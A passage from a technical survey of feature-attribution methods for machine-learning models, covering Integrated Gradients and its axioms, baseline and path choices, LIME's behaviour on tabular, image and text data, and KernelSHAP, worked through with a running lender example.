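Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody knew the correct map for any image. Their comparison is good evidence that averaging makes maps clearer but weak evidence that it makes them more accurate. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be central to the network's decision. SmoothGrad also does not fix saturation. In the ReLU example at x = 2, the average slope with σ = 0.5 is only about 0.02, because few noisy copies fall below 1.

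### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients gets past flat regions by starting at a baseline x′ and collecting slopes all the way to x. The attribution of feature i is

IGi(x, x′) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the feature's average slope along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves. In the saturated example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score.

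The points on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the applicant are (2t, t). The slope for income is t², which averages 1/3, and the slope for savings is 4t², which averages 4/3. Multiplying these averages by the distances 2 and 1 gives (2/3, 4/3), which add up to 2.

Completeness holds in general, and the proof is short. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t·(x − x′)) be the score at point t on the line. By the chain rule,

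g′(t) = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t·(x − x′)).

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′).

The proof still holds if the function has a few corners along the line, as networks built from ReLUs can, but the slopes must exist at almost every point of the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that this condition can fail. For max(x1, x2), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the corner, where the slopes do not exist, so the attribution does not exist either.

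With a distribution D of baselines, the attribution is the average over baselines X′ drawn from D, a form that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*:

IGi(x, D) = E[ (xi − X′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (X′ + t·(x − X′)) dt ].

These attributions sum to f(x) − E[f(X′)], because each baseline's attributions sum to f(x) − f(X′). A single baseline is the special case in which D always returns the same input.

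In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the attributions' sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness therefore provides a way to check the approximation. With ten points, each at the far end of its interval, the applicant's attributions sum to 2.31, and with 100 points they sum to 2.03.

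Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts the chemical activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method mainly by axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separates a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Besides completeness, they ask for the following:

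- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second part, also called *dummy*, requires an attribution of 0 for any feature the model ignores.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a·f + b·g are a times those for f plus b times those for g.
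- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all of them wherever the proof of completeness applies. It depends only on the slopes of f, which are the same for every implementation of f, and slopes add when functions add. A feature that keeps its baseline value gets 0, so if only one feature differs from its baseline, completeness assigns it the whole change in f. Two features with equal baseline values and equal input values stay equal along the straight path, which gives symmetry. The plain gradient fails the first part of sensitivity, as the saturated example showed.

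DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) instead pass the score backwards through the network. At each layer, a rule divides every unit's share among the units that feed it. Both methods replace slopes with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. However, Sarpong and Commey note that one version of LRP equals gradient times input for ReLU networks without constant terms.

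### Why Shapley values give a different answer

The applicant's results so far, with the Shapley values for the baseline (0, 0), are:

| Method | Income | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the same total, and both do it by following routes from the baseline to the applicant. A *path method* takes any route γ(t) with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x and assigns feature i

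∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (γ(t)) · γi′(t) dt.

The proof of completeness works for every such route. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line, on which income and savings grow together. Shapley values average the attributions over all orders of adding features, and each order is a route that changes one feature at a time. For the applicant, the two routes of this kind go through (2, 0) and (0, 1), and averaging their attributions gives (1, 1).

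Integrated Gradients is the machine-learning version of the *Aumann–Shapley value*, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for games with a continuum of players. If we cut the applicant's income and savings into m equal pieces each, treat each piece as a player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's pieces, then m = 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values, (1, 1). The result is about (0.83, 1.17) with m = 2 and (0.70, 1.30) with m = 10, and it approaches (2/3, 4/3) as m grows. When many small pieces arrive in random order, the two features grow at nearly the same rate, so almost every route stays close to the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses.

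For a product of powers with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the score in proportion to the exponents, which are 1 and 2 for the lender. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this fairer than an equal split. Their example is x1¹⁰⁰·x2, where Shapley values give each feature half of the score and Integrated Gradients gives x1 100/101 of it. The proportions depend only on the exponents, so the applicant at (200, 0.1), who also scores 2, gets (2/3, 4/3) again. Integrated Gradients therefore reflects the size of each feature in a product no better than Shapley values do.

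The choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values seems less clear for other functions. For min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to x1, the feature that limits it, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

Integrated Gradients attributions can also change abruptly when the input changes slightly. For max(x1, x2), they are (0, 1.01) at the input (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley values change only from (0.5, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.5). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that these jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max functions, but that the attributions change at a bounded rate if the model's gradient does.

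### The uniqueness claim and its repair

The original paper justified Integrated Gradients by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found a gap in the argument for each claim.

The first step relied on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. The theorem assumes that a project's cost never falls when a participant demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues show that it does not carry over to neural networks, whose scores can fall as a feature grows and whose attributions can be negative. The axioms also allow routes that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes. For example, let savings rise from 0 to 2, then income from 0 to 2, and then let savings fall back to 1. This route is complete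 and gives the applicant attributions of 8 for income and −6 for savings, even though higher savings never lower the score in this model.

To fix this, they add an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of *monotone* path methods, in which each feature moves in one direction only. To prove this, they add to f a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and use linearity to remove the added function's contribution. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both belong to this class, so these axioms do not single out either one.

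The second step failed because symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can use the straight line in those cases and any other path elsewhere, and still satisfy symmetry. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives such a counterexample, but it gives no reason to abandon the straight line, which is still the simplest choice.

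Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with *affine scale invariance*, the same condition on units and zero points that Sundararajan and Najmi used for single-baseline Shapley values. Suppose every feature differs from its baseline. We can then rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Because all features now equal each other at the baseline and at the input, symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path onto the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x. Among methods based on a single monotone path, Integrated Gradients is therefore the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

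Shapley values satisfy both axioms too, but they average many paths. To single out Integrated Gradients among all attribution methods, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need stronger axioms, and they prove three such results:

- One uses *proportionality*: if the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to the feature's value. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (16, 48), as this requires, while Shapley values give (19, 45).
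- Another uses *symmetric monotonicity*, which compares attributions per unit of change. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between the baseline and the input, its attribution per unit must not be greater either, even when the two features belong to different models.
- The last assumes the split by exponents and extends it to other smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials.

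These theorems are sound, but they favor Integrated Gradients only for someone who already wants each theorem's distinguishing axiom. The split by exponents comes close to assuming the result. Proportionality makes sense for investors in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for the features of a model. They doubt that any single attribution method is best, and present the axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is suitable.

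### Choosing a baseline and a path

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near 0, so that the attributions add up to approximately the input's score. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, because a low score alone is not enough. For example, someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly until its score for "elephant" is 0, but attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the alteration.

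A black image meets both conditions, but it makes the factor xi − x′i equal to 0 for every black pixel, so a blackbird's feathers get no credit even if the network relies on them. Likewise, the applicant's savings get no credit with the baseline (0, 1), which gives the attributions (2, 0).

Averaging over several baselines reduces this problem. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced *expected gradients*, which replaces the single baseline with an average, usually over training examples. This requires more computation and access to data. Averaging can also hide effects. If half of the baselines are at (1, 1) and half at (3, 1), the applicant's income gets +1 from the first group and −1 from the second, so its average attribution is 0 even though income matters in both comparisons.

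*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines on the line between x′ and x, which gives more weight to slopes near the input. The resulting attributions don't satisfy completeness with respect to x′. If the baselines are spread evenly along the lender's line, their average score is 0.5, and the attributions (0.5, 1) sum to 1.5 instead of 2.

A separate concern is that the slopes at points between the baseline and the input may be as arbitrary as the outputs at the impossible inputs that Shapley values use. The line from a black image to a photograph consists of darkened photographs, and a line between two people's records may give a yes-or-no feature the value 0.3.

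Several methods therefore replace the straight path. Guided Integrated Gradients first moves the pixels with the smallest slopes, to avoid accumulating noise. Its path depends on the model, so linearity no longer holds in general. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it gradually. Other methods keep the intermediate points plausible by using a generative model, which requires training a second large network to produce realistic images and then running it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes the path follow a causal model of the features. It keeps completeness, but linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance hold only under conditions on the causal model.

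Changing the path between two fixed endpoints has a limited effect because the attributions always sum to the same total. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, add that all such paths give identical attributions in a model without feature interactions. They also noticed that the methods with generated paths had changed the baseline from black to random noise, so it was unclear whether the new paths or the new baseline had produced the reported improvements.

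To find out, they tested the two changes separately on three image datasets and two classifiers, using nine measures of quality. They straightened paths from two generative models while keeping the endpoints. For a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, the straight lines did better than the original paths in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For a second model, whose paths were straighter to begin with, they did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the other 25. Straight lines from a single random-noise baseline, with no generative model, did better than the diffusion paths in 40 comparisons and worse in none. Compared with the second model's paths, they did better in 23 and worse in 5.

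Averaging over straight-line paths from 16 noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. One measure deletes pixels in order of attribution and tracks how fast the predicted probability falls; lower scores are better. The average over noise baselines scored 0.09, compared with 0.14 for the better of the two generated-path methods and 0.26 for the black baseline. It requires 16 times as many gradient evaluations as a single baseline.

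The test may partly explain the size of the advantage over black. It deletes a pixel by giving it the average colour of the training images, which is usually closer to the middle of the noise distribution than to black. This choice of colour does not affect the comparison between curved and straight paths with the same endpoints, which is the best evidence against generated paths. Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods that find paths inside a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them.

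## Local surrogate models

Local surrogate methods need only the model's outputs at synthetic inputs near x, whereas gradient and path methods need a model with useful gradients and access to its internals to compute them efficiently. The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

### The objective and the algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the model g, from a class G of simple models, that minimises

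L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g).

The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x. The penalty Ω(g) measures complexity, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear formula. Their loss is a weighted squared error,

L = Σ πx(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², with πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where the sum runs over the invented inputs z. D is a distance, and the width σ (also called the bandwidth) controls how fast an input's weight falls as it moves away from x.

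The model f receives the full input z, but g receives only z′, a simplified description of z as a list of ones and zeros. This *interpretable representation* is necessary because the features inside a model may mean nothing to a reader. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide x into parts that a person can recognise. Every part of x is present, so x′ is a list of ones.
2. Remove parts at random to get a sample z′, and turn each z′ back into an ordinary input z.
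3. Compute f(z) for each sample.
4. Weight each sample by πx(z).
5. Fit g. To get a linear formula with at most K terms, LIME first picks K parts with the Lasso, whose penalty sets many weights to exactly 0, and then refits those K weights by least squares.

The time needed to compute an explanation depends on the number of samples and the speed of f. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

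### Words, patches and bins

The type of data determines what a part is and what it means to remove one:

| Data | A part of the input | What happens when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A word | LIME deletes the word |
| Image | A *superpixel*, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels | LIME paints the patch in its average colour or a fixed colour |
| Table | A feature's value lying in the same range as in x | LIME draws a value from another range |

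Tabular data needs the most complicated sampling procedure, because a feature such as income cannot just be removed. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the public software handles this by default. The software divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For every sample and every feature, it picks a bin at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The entry in z′ is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as x and 0 otherwise. A sample with k features in a different bin gets the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where the bandwidth ν is √(0.75d) for d features. The output therefore describes the effect of ranges, such as "income between 1.5 and 7.8 raises the score".

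With this default, even a sample that differs from x in every feature has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, however many features there are. The neighbourhood therefore covers the whole range of the data, with samples near x weighted only mildly more than distant ones.

A poor choice of parts can hide what a model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found a practical case in scanned documents, where classifiers trained on a standard collection often rely on identification codes printed on the page. They explained 60 predictions with LIME, using boxes around the printed text as parts, and the code ranked first in 15 of them. When they instead used superpixels from a common algorithm called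 SLIC, the superpixels merged the small code with its background. The code then reached the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents and ranked about 39th on average in the other 10.

### Switching the applicant's features off

For the lender's model, let the parts be income and savings, and let an absent feature take its value from the baseline (0, 0). There are only four possible samples, so no random sampling is needed. Let the weight halve with each feature removed:

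| Features present | Input | Score | Weight | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 16/9 |
| Income only | (2, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Savings only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | −8/9 |

The last column comes from the best linear formula, w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2. The two features play the same role in this table, so w1 = w2 = w, and the weighted squared error is

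(2 − w0 − 2w)² + (w0 + w)² + ¼·w0².

Setting its two derivatives to 0 gives 9w0 + 12w = 8 and 3w0 + 5w = 4, so w = 4/3 and w0 = −8/9.

The surrogate predicts 16/9 for the applicant, whose actual score is 2. Its slopes add up to 8/3, but the applicant's and baseline's scores differ by 2, so completeness fails. As long as all four samples have nonzero weight, changing the weights cannot make the fit exact, because no linear formula matches all four scores.

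The slopes also depend on how fast the weights fall. If each removal multiplies the weight by r, both slopes equal 2/(1 + r). With r = 1, every sample counts equally and the slopes are (1, 1). As r approaches 0, the slopes approach (2, 2), because the fit then depends almost entirely on what happens when a single feature is removed, and removing either one reduces the applicant's score to zero.

### Perturbing the applicant with noise

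Another version of LIME adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each feature instead of using ones and zeros. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, weighting all samples equally because most already lie near x. For the lender's model, the slopes approach (1 + σ², 4) as the number of samples grows.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove the general result behind these numbers in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. With independent noise, the surrogate's slopes equal the gradient averaged over the noisy inputs, which is the quantity SmoothGrad estimates. The least-squares slope for feature i is the covariance between that feature and the score, divided by σ². By Stein's lemma, a standard fact about the normal distribution, this ratio equals the average of ∂f/∂xi over the noisy inputs.

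The lender's slope for income is x2². Its average is the square of the mean of x2 plus the variance, which is 1 + σ² when savings are centred on 1. The slope for savings is 2·x1·x2, which averages 2·2·1 = 4 because the noise in the two features is independent. Income therefore has the larger average slope only when σ exceeds √3.

| σ | Slopes (income, savings) | Surrogate's prediction at x | R² | Samples with a negative feature |
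|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.01, 4) | 2.02 | 0.99 | 0% |
| 0.5 | (1.25, 4) | 2.5 | 0.85 | 2% |
| 1 | (2, 4) | 4 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 10 | 0.34 | 42% |

R² is the share of the variation in the samples' scores that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than predicting a constant. At σ = 1, the surrogate predicts a score of 4 for the applicant, which is enough for approval, although the lender declines the application. At σ = 2, more than 40% of the samples have negative income or savings, which no applicant can have.

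Both rankings are correct averages over their own neighbourhoods, but the narrow one is more useful for understanding small changes. Wider neighbourhoods give steadier explanations. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a model's gradient never exceeds a length M, the slopes change at a rate of at most M/(2σ) as x moves. Their theoretical bound on the number of samples grows when σ is very small or very large. In their experiments, far fewer samples were enough, and smaller widths converged faster.

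### What tabular LIME computes in the limit

With bins and weights, the result is harder to predict. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the default tabular method also converges to a fixed answer as the number of samples grows, and they give a formula for it. Because the method samples features independently and its weights are products of one factor per feature, the formula simplifies to

βj = (weighted average score of samples in x's bin for feature j) − (weighted average score of the other samples).

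The coefficients satisfy the linearity and dummy axioms, as Integrated Gradients attributions do. Everyone whose feature values fall in the same bins gets the same explanation. The surrogate therefore makes the same prediction for all of them, even when f does not, so completeness fails again. Two nearly identical people on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get very different explanations.

The coefficient also differs from the model's slope. If the score is linear with weight λj on the feature, the coefficient is λj times the gap between the feature's average in x's bin and the mean of its averages in the other bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The gap is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33 for a value of 1 and −3.33 for a value of −1, although the model's slope is the same at both. With five bins, the averages are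 −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Both values fall in the middle bin, where the gap is 0, so the feature's coefficient is 0 however large λj is. When Garreau and von Luxburg went from four bins to five with a linear model of ten features, all ten coefficients became nearly 0.

The choice of bandwidth can distort a surrogate's coefficients in a similar way. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) weighted the samples by their ordinary distance from x instead of counting changed bins. They explained the model 10x1 − 10x2, which ignores the other eight features. At a bandwidth of 1, the surrogate's coefficients for x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equal and opposite effects in the model. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 was 0, but the coefficient of x1 was not.

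The default weights rule out this cancellation for linear models, because the gap in the formula above does not depend on the bandwidth. The problem remains for other models. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the bandwidth for a nonlinear model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign. As the bandwidth shrinks to 0, all coefficients go to 0, because every sample with any real weight then shares all its bins with x, leaving no variation from which to estimate the coefficients. They recommend large bandwidths for this reason and consider the default satisfactory. Large bandwidths make the coefficients more dependable but less local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the bandwidth is particularly hard to tune when there are many features.

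### What LIME computes for images and text

By default, LIME removes each superpixel of an image with probability ½. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that, when the bandwidth is large, a superpixel's coefficient is the average score with the superpixel present minus the average score with it absent. Coefficients for tabular data are the same kind of difference.

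They tested the formula on a simple detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of some shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1 and the others get 0. If it covers p superpixels, each of these gets about 1/2^(p−1). The coefficients of a shape that covers five superpixels add up to only 5/16, because the detector rarely outputs 1 when LIME removes half of the image at random. The lender's on/off table has the same structure with p = 2 and a score of 2, which is why equal weights gave slopes of 2·½ = 1.

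For a linear model, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and the replacement colour. The default replacement is the superpixel's average colour, so a superpixel of uniform colour gets a coefficient of 0. Integrated Gradients likewise gives black pixels an attribution of 0 when the baseline is black.

LIME's explanations resemble those of Integrated Gradients for smooth networks too. Garreau and Mardaoui added up the Integrated Gradients attributions within each superpixel and compared the five highest-scoring superpixels with LIME's top five. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the much deeper InceptionV3, against about 0.05 for superpixels chosen at random. The connection does not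 hold for tree-based models, because their gradients are 0 almost everywhere.

Mardaoui and Garreau derived the corresponding limit for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applied this result to a small text classifier built on attention, a mechanism that weights words before combining them. Under the paper's assumptions, LIME's coefficients are roughly a linear function of the attention weights plus a constant, and they differ considerably from gradient explanations of the same model.

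### Too few samples

The limits describe an infinite number of samples. With a finite number, two runs on the same input give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned against overlooking this uncertainty. *ABLE* (2025) calls an explanation stable if neither a new random seed nor a little noise in the input changes it much.

Telnoff and colleagues measured the effect of the seed. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and computed the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 when two runs put the parts in the same order:

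| Parts | Rank correlation between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels (LIME's default) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Much of the difference comes from the number of parts. A regression with 16 unknown weights needs far fewer samples than one with several hundred, and the correlations rose as Telnoff and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 8,000. Garreau and Mardaoui's theoretical guarantee requires far more samples. The number required grows with at least the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by at least 128.

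Sampling noise can matter in small problems too. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on six features from US census data, using 1,500 samples for each prediction. Drawing a second set of samples from the same source changed the most important feature for 8% of the predictions. More samples would reduce this error, and repeating the run is an easy way to detect it.

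### Samples unlike the data

Tabular LIME draws each feature separately, so its samples lose all correlations between features and can be unrealistic. Drawing more samples does not fix this problem. In Burger's census experiment, an anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's default samples, compared with 10.1% of real records that the detector had not seen.

Burger also fitted surrogates to real records resembling the person whose prediction was being explained. The most important feature in these surrogates differed from that in the default surrogates in 90% of cases. The default surrogates also predicted the forest's output less accurately for the 50 most similar real people in a separate set, with a mean squared error of 0.0172, compared with 0.0064 for the surrogates fitted to real records.

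The lost correlations may not be the main cause, because LIME's default samples are also much more spread out. Burger shuffled each feature separately among the similar records, which breaks the correlations but keeps the samples nearby. The error rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, but the most important feature changed in 20.4% of cases. So surrogates can approximate a model about equally well near a person and still differ in which feature they rank as most important.

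Noise can produce impossible inputs even when it has the same correlations as the real data. With five numerical census features, adding independent normal noise produced impossible records 72.9% of the time, and adding correlated noise did so 73.2% of the time. Most people have zero capital gains and zero capital losses. Independent noise makes each of these zeros negative with probability ½, so at least one becomes negative with probability ¾.

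Whether such samples are a fault depends on the question, as it does for the impossible inputs used in Shapley values. When the question is about a real applicant, there is an extra reason to avoid them in fitting a surrogate, because a simple g has limited flexibility and would use part of it to imitate f on inputs that no applicant will ever have.

### Surrogates too simple to fit

The third source of error is the linear formula itself, which cannot reproduce the lender's product over any neighbourhood of nonzero width, as the falling R² in the noise table shows. This error remains even with unlimited samples from the right distribution. Narrowing the neighbourhood reduces it for a smooth model, but not for one that jumps at x.

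Burger tested this with a network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He chose 50 inputs on the boundary between the classes, where the network's probability is close to 0.5. Around each input, he fitted a logistic regression, whose boundary is a straight line, to 3,000 noisy samples. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094, about twice as large, within a distance of 0.3 from the input. With only two features and 3,000 samples, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The straight boundary matched the network's overall division of the plane but not its curve near the input. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have helped, but the surrogate would then have described less of the model.

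The other remedy is a more flexible surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) proposes a nonlinear surrogate, HF-LIME, and reports significantly lower errors than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, with less variation across neighbourhood widths. The reader then has to understand a more complicated g. A neighbourhood must still be chosen whatever the surrogate, since by a no-free-lunch theorem no single method is best in every neighbourhood.

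### What the fit score detects

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well g fits the samples and using this score to choose between kinds of surrogate. A low score is a warning that g is too simple. For example, it would reveal the cancellation with five bins, because a surrogate whose coefficients are all 0 explains none of the variation.

A high score is weaker evidence because it is an average, which distant samples can dominate. In Burger's crescent experiment, only 4.3% of the samples lay within 0.3 of the input, which is why the overall figure was much better than the local one. On another measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement on a constant prediction, the surrogates scored 0.74 overall but 0.26 near the input.

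The score is also computed on the samples used to fit the surrogate, so it doesn't measure whether they are realistic, and a formula that perfectly fits impossible applicants gets a perfect score. With few samples, the score can also hide noise, because a linear formula with as many weights as samples usually fits them exactly. This may partly explain why R² rose from 0.244 to 0.285 in Telnoff and colleagues' experiment when they made the grid finer, even though the runs agreed less with each other.

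A stable surrogate can also fit poorly. The 4 × 4 grid gave almost the same ranking every time, yet its surrogate left about half of the variation unexplained. SLIC was much more stable than Quickshift but fitted worse. Burger therefore recommends checking three things separately: the error on fresh inputs, both near x and across the neighbourhood; the share of impossible or unusual samples; and how much the coefficients change when the sampling changes.

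### Trees and rules instead of lines

LIME's objective allows any simple model as g. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes decision trees as a typical choice because they are readable and can fit nonlinear boundaries.

On the lender's on/off table, the linear surrogate has an R² of 0.8 and predicts a score of −8/9 for an applicant with neither income nor savings. A decision tree with two questions fits all four scores exactly, giving 2 if income and savings are both present and 0 otherwise. This can also be written as a rule, which makes the interaction explicit, whereas the linear surrogate's slopes (4/3, 4/3) could also come from an additive model.

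Trees do worse with smooth changes. Near the applicant, the score rises steadily with savings, but a tree can only approximate this in steps, and each gain in accuracy requires more splits. A tree also has no slope to show how much a little more savings would help. It can look unstable even when the function it represents is stable. In the on/off table, splitting on income first or savings first works equally well, so two runs may produce different trees that make identical predictions. Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, looks for a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, rather than imitating the score.

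## Attribution and surrogates as one approximation problem

A Shapley value is an average of a feature's marginal contributions, while LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs. KernelSHAP connects the two by fitting a linear formula to obtain Shapley values.

### Shapley values by regression

Take the on/off version of LIME, in which each feature is either present (zi = 1) or absent (zi = 0), and fit the formula φ0 + φ1z1 + ... + φdzd to the value function v by weighted least squares. Lundberg and Lee looked for weights that turn the slopes into Shapley values. The answer is the *Shapley kernel*, which gives a coalition S the weight

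π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is 0, so the weight is infinite and the formula must match v exactly at both:

φ0 = v(∅) and φ0 + φ1 + ... + φd = v(N).

Together, these two constraints give completeness. Software can either use them to eliminate two unknowns or replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as 10⁶, as *shapr* (2025) suggests. Abraham Charnes and colleagues published the regression form in 1988, long before anyone applied it to machine learning.

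For the lender's model with the baseline (0, 0), v is 2 for the full coalition and 0 for the others. The kernel gives "income only" and "savings only" a weight of 1/(2·1·1) = ½ each. The constraints are φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 2, and the quantity to minimise is

½·(φ1 − 0)² + ½·(φ2 − 0)².

Substituting φ2 = 2 − φ1 and setting the derivative to 0 gives φ1 − (2 − φ1) = 0, so the attribution is (1, 1), the same as the average over arrival orders. LIME's slopes for the same four scores were (4/3, 4/3), because its formula did not have to match the applicant's score and the baseline's exactly. KernelSHAP's formula also has errors, such as predicting a score of 1 for someone with the applicant's income and no savings, whose actual score is 0.

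To see why the kernel works for any number of features, it is enough to check that the regression and Shapley's formula agree on the sum of the attributions and on the difference between any two of them. The constraints take care of the sum. Setting the derivatives of the constrained problem to 0 shows that φi − φj is a weighted average of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over all coalitions S that contain neither feature, with weights proportional to π(S ∪ {i}). For Shapley values, the same difference is an average with weights |S|!·(d − |S| − 2)!/(d − 1)!. Writing out π for a coalition of size |S| + 1 gives a constant multiple of these weights, so the two averages are equal.

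*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) fills gaps in Lundberg and Lee's proof and corrects their uniqueness theorem. Contrary to their claim, symmetry does not follow from *consistency*, the requirement that a feature's attribution must not fall if none of its marginal contributions falls. For example, a rule that always adds income first and savings second is complete and consistent, but it gives the applicant (0, 2) even though the two features play the same role in v.

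LIME's weights fall steadily as more features go missing, but the Shapley kernel gives inputs close to the baseline as much weight as inputs close to x. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 1/10, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700.

When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fits the formula to them. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) could not establish whether this estimate is unbiased, but in 250 runs on one census prediction, almost all of its error came from random variation. They reduced that variation by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement.

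Other weights give other known quantities. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, work out several cases, and the last column applies them to the lender:

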